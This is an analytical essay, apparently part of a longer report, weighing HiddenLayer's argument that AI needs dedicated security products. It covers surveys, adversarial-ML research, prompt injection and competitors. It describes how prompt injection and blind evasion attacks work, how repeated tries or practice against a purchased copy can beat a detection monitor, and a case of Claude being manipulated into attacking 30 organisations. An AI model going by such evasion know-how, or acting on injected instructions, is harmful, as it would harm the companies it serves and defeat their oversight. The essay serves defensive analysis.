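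The main finding of 2026 was that agents accounted for more than one in eight reported AI breaches. The release does not say how many respondents reported a breach. If 100 did, one in eight is about 12 companies, and random variation alone gives a 95% range of roughly 7% to 20% for agents' share. At most about 172 could have reported one, since 31% of the 250 respondents did not know whether they had had a breach, and even then the range would be about 8% to 18%. The finding can't show that agents are riskier than other AI, because that depends on how many of the companies used them.

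These ranges assume that HiddenLayer drew its respondents at random, but the company does not say who chose them or how. Pearcy describes the 2025 group as leaders responsible for securing or developing AI, who are more likely than most to have thought about attacks on it. Their seniority may also have affected their answers. When SANS, a security training organisation, asked leaders and the staff who do the work an identically worded question, 50% of the leaders said their company had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of the staff.

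The larger problem is that none of the releases defines an "AI breach". In 2026 the most cited source of breaches, at 35%, was malware in public "model and code repositories", which could include attacks on ordinary software. The year before, 45% had named malware in models from public repositories, so the figure fell even though the category apparently widened. The report page also discusses deepfakes and AI-powered malware. A respondent whose finance department had paid a fraudster who used a cloned voice might reasonably have reported an AI breach, although nobody had attacked the company's AI.

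### Independent evidence on attacks

Early research by others supports HiddenLayer's claim that companies were unprepared. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a model developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. Many security analysts assumed that popular toolkits for building models were already safe against adversarial attacks. The researchers acknowledged that their sample left out start-ups and leaned towards fields where security matters most, so companies in general may have been even less prepared.

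But the interviews measured how prepared and worried organisations were, not how often they were attacked. Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, while two chose adversarial examples. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst said the company's main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". A model may also be unprotected because its owner has not tried to protect it, even if existing controls could. Kumar and colleagues wanted to close the gap by extending the process that software companies already used to build secure products, and CISA proposed much the same thing three years later.

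In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) also asked about real attacks. Their 139 practitioners, recruited through personal contacts and online communities, reported some cases of evasion and poisoning but still seemed more worried about ordinary threats such as weak access control. The researchers inferred that attacks on models were less common than other security incidents, and noticed that participants confused attacks with accidental failures. If specialists make that mistake in a questionnaire that describes each attack, HiddenLayer's respondents could have made it too.

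Much academic work on evasion relies on gradients, which show which small changes to an input would most alter a model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who had used one, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). Attackers still target models in other ways. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes blind changes to the input as the most practical attack, since they require neither knowledge of the model nor any queries to it. The malware makers who pasted in news stories about Donald Trump were doing something of this kind. Such attacks support step 4, but, as in the Cylance case, HiddenLayer's original monitor would have no probing of the model to detect.

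More recent surveys by others give lower totals than HiddenLayer's. Industry Today's *1/3 of Companies Experienced an AI Security Incident* (2024) reports that HackerOne, which also sells security services, found in 2024 that a third of organisations had had an AI-related security incident in the past year, less than half of HiddenLayer's 77% for the same year. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* reports a Gartner survey in which 41% of organisations had had an incident, but 60% of the incidents were data compromises by insiders and only 27% were malicious attacks on the organisation's AI infrastructure. If each affected organisation had one incident, about 11% of organisations had suffered such an attack. This rough estimate suggests that a survey's headline figure can be much higher than the share of organisations whose AI infrastructure was maliciously attacked.

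Surveys and news reports often put attacks on AI together with attacks made with AI. ITPro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate* covers a Gartner survey that asked about both. Some respondents had seen criminals use prompts to manipulate AI assistants, which is evidence for step 4. But 32% had faced deepfake audio aimed at voice recognition, and 30% had faced deepfakes aimed at face recognition or identity checks. Those cases are harder to classify, because using a fake video to fool a face recognition model is an attack on AI as well as with it, but using the same video to fool an employee is only an attack with AI.

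A case from November 2025 shows how easily attacks on AI models can be confused with attacks that use them. The IBM Institute for Business Value wrote that hackers had "exploited vulnerabilities" in Anthropic's model Claude to attack 30 organisations. The hackers did manipulate Claude, which gave Anthropic reason to strengthen its defences, but they used it to attack the organisations' own systems. A count of AI attacks might record 30 incidents, although the case gives no evidence that anyone attacked a model belonging to any of the 30 organisations.

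## Whether AI needs its own security products

HiddenLayer's conclusion that AI needs its own security products (step 5) holds only if a separate product closes the gap better or more cheaply than the alternatives. The model's developer or the vendor that already protects a company's computers could add protection for AI, or the company's own engineers could build the system so that a fooled model can do little harm.

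### Who else could close the gap

A developer has the most direct control over its model. Cylance fixed the 2019 bypass itself, and the developer of a language model can train it to resist instructions hidden in documents. But OpenAI doesn't know which of a bank's records are confidential or which payments the bank's agent should be able to make. A bank that rents models from several developers would also depend on several different sets of safeguards. HiddenLayer can also point to the unnamed frontier model provider among its customers, which can build a leading model and still uses an outside security company. How much that proves depends on what the provider uses, and HiddenLayer describes the work only as support in securing the provider's users, which could mean anything from scanning files to monitoring every conversation.

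Established security vendors already compete for this business. CrowdStrike, a large company known for software that monitors computers for intrusions, sells AI Detection and Response, almost the same name HiddenLayer gave its own product in 2024. According to CrowdStrike's *AI Security*, the product covers agents, models and prompts. CrowdStrike customers can buy it without vetting a new supplier.

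CrowdStrike competes with HiddenLayer but also sells HiddenLayer's software in its online marketplace. According to CrowdStrike's listing, *HiddenLayer AISec Platform*, HiddenLayer's alerts go to CrowdStrike's console, where security staff can deal with them alongside other threats. In June, HiddenLayer (2026) announced that it had joined the partner programme for Databricks' AI gateway, a checkpoint between a company's applications and the models they use. Such partnerships bring HiddenLayer customers but leave it dependent on larger companies that could build similar checks themselves.

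Better engineering does not require detecting attacks. David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, recommended it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on the agency's website in December 2025. He endorsed a strict form of least privilege from an online discussion, in which a language model processing an outside party's text has only the access that party would have. An assistant reading a stranger's email, for example, should not be able to use the company's payment system, because the stranger would not be allowed to.

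The rule makes the assistant safer but less useful. Many jobs that companies might give an agent, such as paying a supplier's invoice, begin with a document from outside. A company that wants the whole job automated has to accept some risk, have a person approve each payment, or watch the agent closely. HiddenLayer's case for a product is strongest when the company chooses to watch the agent, which needs access that an attacker would like to misuse.

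### The investors' case

M12, Microsoft's venture fund, and Moore Strategic Ventures led HiddenLayer's $50 million funding round in September 2023. Graham (2023) explained M12's reasoning on the day of the announcement in *Why we invested in HiddenLayer’s vision of creating safer AI application*. He wrote that a new category of computing infrastructure appears every seven to ten years, attackers soon learn to exploit it, and start-ups then build the defences. His examples were networks, servers, endpoints (laptops and other devices), the cloud and identity systems, and he expected AI to follow the same course.

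Graham also observed that the defences for each new layer are often "the same conceptual product", rebuilt for the new setting. He meant this as a selling point, since HiddenLayer's monitor would feel familiar to any security team. But the similarity also helps HiddenLayer's competitors, because if monitoring a model is much like monitoring a laptop, a company that already monitors millions of laptops has a good start.

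His examples are all layers that produced a security market, but not every new weakness has led to one. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the website runs them. Companies bought firewalls for their websites, but the lasting fix was better programming. David C wrote that these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare because developers adopted better defaults and methods. The main method is the parameterised query, which keeps a visitor's text separate from the command so that the database can never run it.

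David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally complete fix, because a language model has no built-in way to separate commands from other text. If he is right, companies will keep needing ways to reduce the risk, and some will pay for them. That supports M12's prediction of a lasting market, though the products in it wouldn't be able to fully solve the problem.

Graham wrote that M12 had decided to "follow the money" and had found that data science teams often had little to spend, while most security chiefs had large budgets they could redirect to new threats. This is a good reason to expect sales, but it isn't evidence that the product works. He also wrote that the attack on the founders' previous product had reduced its effectiveness to "near-zero", which is an overstatement even by Skylight's figures.

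Three years later, Dan Williams of Delta-v Capital, which led the next round, said that traditional tools "were built for code and infrastructure, not for models". That is how they started, but CrowdStrike's AI product shows that vendors can extend what they sell, and HiddenLayer has moved towards protecting code. Williams's point applies better to a fraud model than to a coding agent, because many of the actions HiddenLayer watches for in coding agents, such as opening files and running commands, are ones that older security software also monitors.

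All these investors profit if buyers accept the argument. They have also risked a good deal of money on it, which suggests they believe HiddenLayer will grow. They need not believe that AI security will remain a separate market, because they could also profit by selling HiddenLayer to a larger security company.

### What buyers did

HiddenLayer's early sales were modest. On 8 July 2025, Pau and Muppidi (2025) reported in *For Startups Safeguarding AI Models, Revenue Remains Modest*, an article for the technology news site The Information, that corporate buyers had been slow to pay for products that protect AI models. HiddenLayer had passed $5 million in annualized revenue by autumn 2024. It told potential investors that it was aiming for $10 million by the end of that year and $30 million by the end of 2025, according to a person who had spoken with its executives. Eight days after the article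 appeared, HiddenLayer (2025) announced a new head of sales and referred to "surging demand".

Other security start-ups were finding it easier to make money from worries about AI. *Cybersecurity Startups' Revenue Surges on AI Threats*, another article by Muppidi for The Information, described Chainguard, which finds weaknesses in open-source software, including software behind popular AI models. Chainguard's annualized revenue had risen nearly sevenfold in a year, to roughly $40 million. Buyers were evidently willing to spend on risks connected with AI, but Chainguard was selling a more familiar kind of protection.

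HiddenLayer announced a $100 million funding round on 2 September 2026, bringing the total it has raised to about $156 million. The company reported that its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions) had grown more than tenfold in a year and that it had signed over 50 new customers. Sestito told TechCrunch that this revenue was in the tens of millions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026).

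"Tens of millions" means less than $100 million. Recurring revenue grew more than tenfold, so it must have been below $10 million a year earlier. If it is now $30 million, for example, it was below $3 million then.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Growing more than tenfold from the $5 million HiddenLayer had in autumn 2024 would bring its revenue above $50 million. If it had met its $10 million target for the end of 2024 and kept that revenue, the same growth would bring it above $100 million, which is more than Sestito claimed. The company therefore either missed the target or lost revenue afterwards, unless the two measures count different things. They may well do so, because annualized revenue usually scales up a recent month or quarter and can include one-off work such as consulting, while recurring revenue counts only subscriptions. If the measures are comparable,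 HiddenLayer also seems unlikely to have met its $30 million target for the end of 2025, because it would have had to more than triple its revenue in about four months.

Most of HiddenLayer's revenue also comes from new customers. CFi.CN's *AI安全市场爆发式增长 HiddenLayer获1亿美元融资* (2026), a Chinese news summary that names no source, reports that customers who joined in the past year produced more than 90% of the growth. Because revenue rose more than tenfold, growth makes up over 90% of current revenue, so first-year customers account for at least 81% of the total (90% of 90%). Most of them have probably not yet had to decide whether to renew. Renewals would be better evidence than first purchases, because by then customers have seen what the software catches and how often it disrupts their work.

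A few large contracts may also account for much of the growth. If recurring revenue rose from $5 million to $50 million and 50 new customers supplied 90% of the increase, they would be paying an average of $810,000 a year each. Some may pay far more than others, and a tenfold increase that came mostly from two or three large customers would be weaker evidence of what companies in general want than the same increase spread evenly over fifty. HiddenLayer's list of new customers does at least cover many industries, including banking, insurance, airlines and pharmaceuticals, as well as US defence and intelligence.

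Mark Hatfield of Ten Eleven Ventures, which has invested in all three of HiddenLayer's rounds, said the sales demonstrated that security teams had concluded that AI "needs its own category of protection". The sales do show that some security teams will now pay for specialised protection, which was doubtful in 2025. But those teams might accept the same protection from a vendor they already use, and the sales aren't evidence that the protection works.

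### The size of the market

Gartner forecast in August that companies would spend $2.835 billion on securing AI in 2026, an increase of 83%, and $4.783 billion in 2027. *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025) had put total spending on information security in 2026 at $244 billion. Even after growing 83%, spending on securing AI would be about 1.2% of that.

Only part of the $2.835 billion is for products like HiddenLayer's.

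| What Gartner counts | 2026 spending, $ million | Forecast growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 67.5% |
| AI usage control | 433 | 73.0% |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 68.0% |
| AI gateways | 251 | 70.9% |
| Other | 1,368 | 67.5% |

Application security, the category that seems closest to HiddenLayer's main business, makes up 18% of the total, and almost half of the total falls under "other". The full figure therefore probably overstates spending on defence against attacks on models by several times.

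Gartner advises buyers to combine their existing security systems with specialised tools. Its analyst Shailendra Upadhyay said that traditional tools often treat AI applications like any other software and "need significant updates" to deal with threats specific to AI. This is more favourable to HiddenLayer than CISA's position that AI is a type of software, but it also assumes that vendors can update the old tools. For governance platforms and gateways, Gartner expects large vendors to keep their lead by adding AI features or integrating specialist products. It sees more room for start-ups in application security and usage control, but expects larger security companies to buy many of them.

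### Rivals and acquisitions

About a year after HiddenLayer's launch, Salesforce Ventures made nearly the same argument in *Welcome, Protect AI!* (2023), which announced its investment in Protect AI, a Seattle start-up. The fund said the start-up's founders recognised that traditional security was "insufficient for the unique risks" of machine learning. It also reported that security chiefs had recently made machine learning security a top-three budget priority. Two years later, Pau and Muppidi found that security chiefs were slow to pay for it.

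Protect AI's first product was a free scanner for notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code. It looked for common risks, including exposed passwords and outside software with known flaws. Companies had been checking ordinary software for both problems for years, but their tools did not cover notebooks. An existing vendor could fill that gap by supporting one more kind of document.

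By 2026 HiddenLayer had many competitors. In July, *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) listed it with companies such as Straiker, which also finds a customer's AI agents, tests them for weaknesses and monitors them in use. Alspach chose the ten for their new products and funding and did not compare how well the products worked. Justin Tibbs of Presidio, which sells and installs technology for other companies, told him that Presidio was trying to work out which young companies it could build a business with, and which had lasting value rather than a narrow feature. Tibbs was speaking about the whole field and did not criticise HiddenLayer. In the same month, another start-up, Neo Security, raised $100 million to protect companies' agents (SiliconANGLE, *Neo Security bags $100M to build the secure control layer*, 2026).

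In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a HiddenLayer rival whose software tests AI applications for weaknesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools* (2026). OpenAI has plenty of engineers, so its decision to buy such a tool is good evidence that specialised security work is useful and hard to reproduce quickly. But the purchase also shows how a separate product can become part of a larger one. Customers who get security testing from their model supplier have less reason to buy it elsewhere. Such acquisitions support HiddenLayer's claim that AI needs specialised protection while weakening the claim that companies will buy it separately.

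Customers still have a reason to want an independent supplier, because a developer has an interest in finding its own model safe and may put little effort into protecting a competitor's. HiddenLayer can offer the same checks for models from several developers. But an established security company such as CrowdStrike can do that too, so independence gives HiddenLayer an advantage only over developers such as OpenAI.

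HiddenLayer also won the 2023 Innovation Sandbox, a contest for start-ups at the RSA security conference, and it advertises that Gartner named it a "Cool Vendor" for AI security. Its researchers hold 39 patents. Judges and patent examiners look mainly for new ideas, and a product built on a new idea can still miss many attacks. Customer reviews would be more useful to a buyer, but in May 2026 Gartner's review site had only six reviews of HiddenLayer, averaging 4.5 out of 5.

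### The limits of detection

David C's main objection to relying on detection is that attackers can reword a malicious instruction endlessly, so a filter that blocks a known phrase will miss the same request in different words. He wrote that no product can fully remove the risk, and told readers to "beware any that claim they can 'stop' prompt injection" and to look for suppliers who understand how their products reduce it. He added that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

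He was addressing the whole industry and named no vendor, but his warning is relevant to some of HiddenLayer's language. The company's September announcement promised "flagging and stopping manipulation" of agents as it happens. That can reasonably mean that the software stops the manipulation it recognises, but a hurried buyer might expect more. HiddenLayer has good reason to know the limits, because its researchers have repeatedly found ways past other companies' safeguards. Pau and Muppidi did name HiddenLayer, but they wrote about its sales, not whether its software works.

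A high detection rate may not stop an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of malicious instructions, and an attacker sends 20 different versions. If each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But if security staff block the attacker at the first alert, the attack has to work on the first try, and the chance falls to 5%. The benefit of monitoring therefore depends on how quickly someone acts on an alert and how easily the attacker can return under another name. An attacker who can buy the monitor and practise on it in private, as Skylight did with Cylance's product, can avoid most of the failed attempts against the real target.

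False alarms matter as well. Suppose the same monitor checks a million messages a day, ten of them malicious, and wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand. It will catch nine or ten attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in a hundred will be genuine. Staff may start to ignore the alerts, and if the software blocks messages automatically, it will interrupt about 1,000 legitimate tasks a day. A buyer needs to know the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate, preferably from a test on the company's own traffic.

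Monitoring is still useful. Even David C advised companies to keep enough records to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs and every tool it uses. He reasoned that attackers will probably have to refine their methods, so a failed attempt to use a tool may give them away early. HiddenLayer's agent products collect much of this information, and a company without the staff to build its own monitoring system could sensibly buy one.

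But he had good reason to put design first. A second detector may miss the same cleverly worded instruction that got past the first, since both have to interpret text. A limit on what the agent can do still works when every detector fails. If an agent can pay only suppliers on a preset list, and only up to $1,000 a day, an attacker who gets past the monitor still can't send $50,000 to a new account. HiddenLayer's software can enforce some rules like this by blocking an agent's actions, without having to recognise an attack. A payment system can enforce the same limits without an AI security product.
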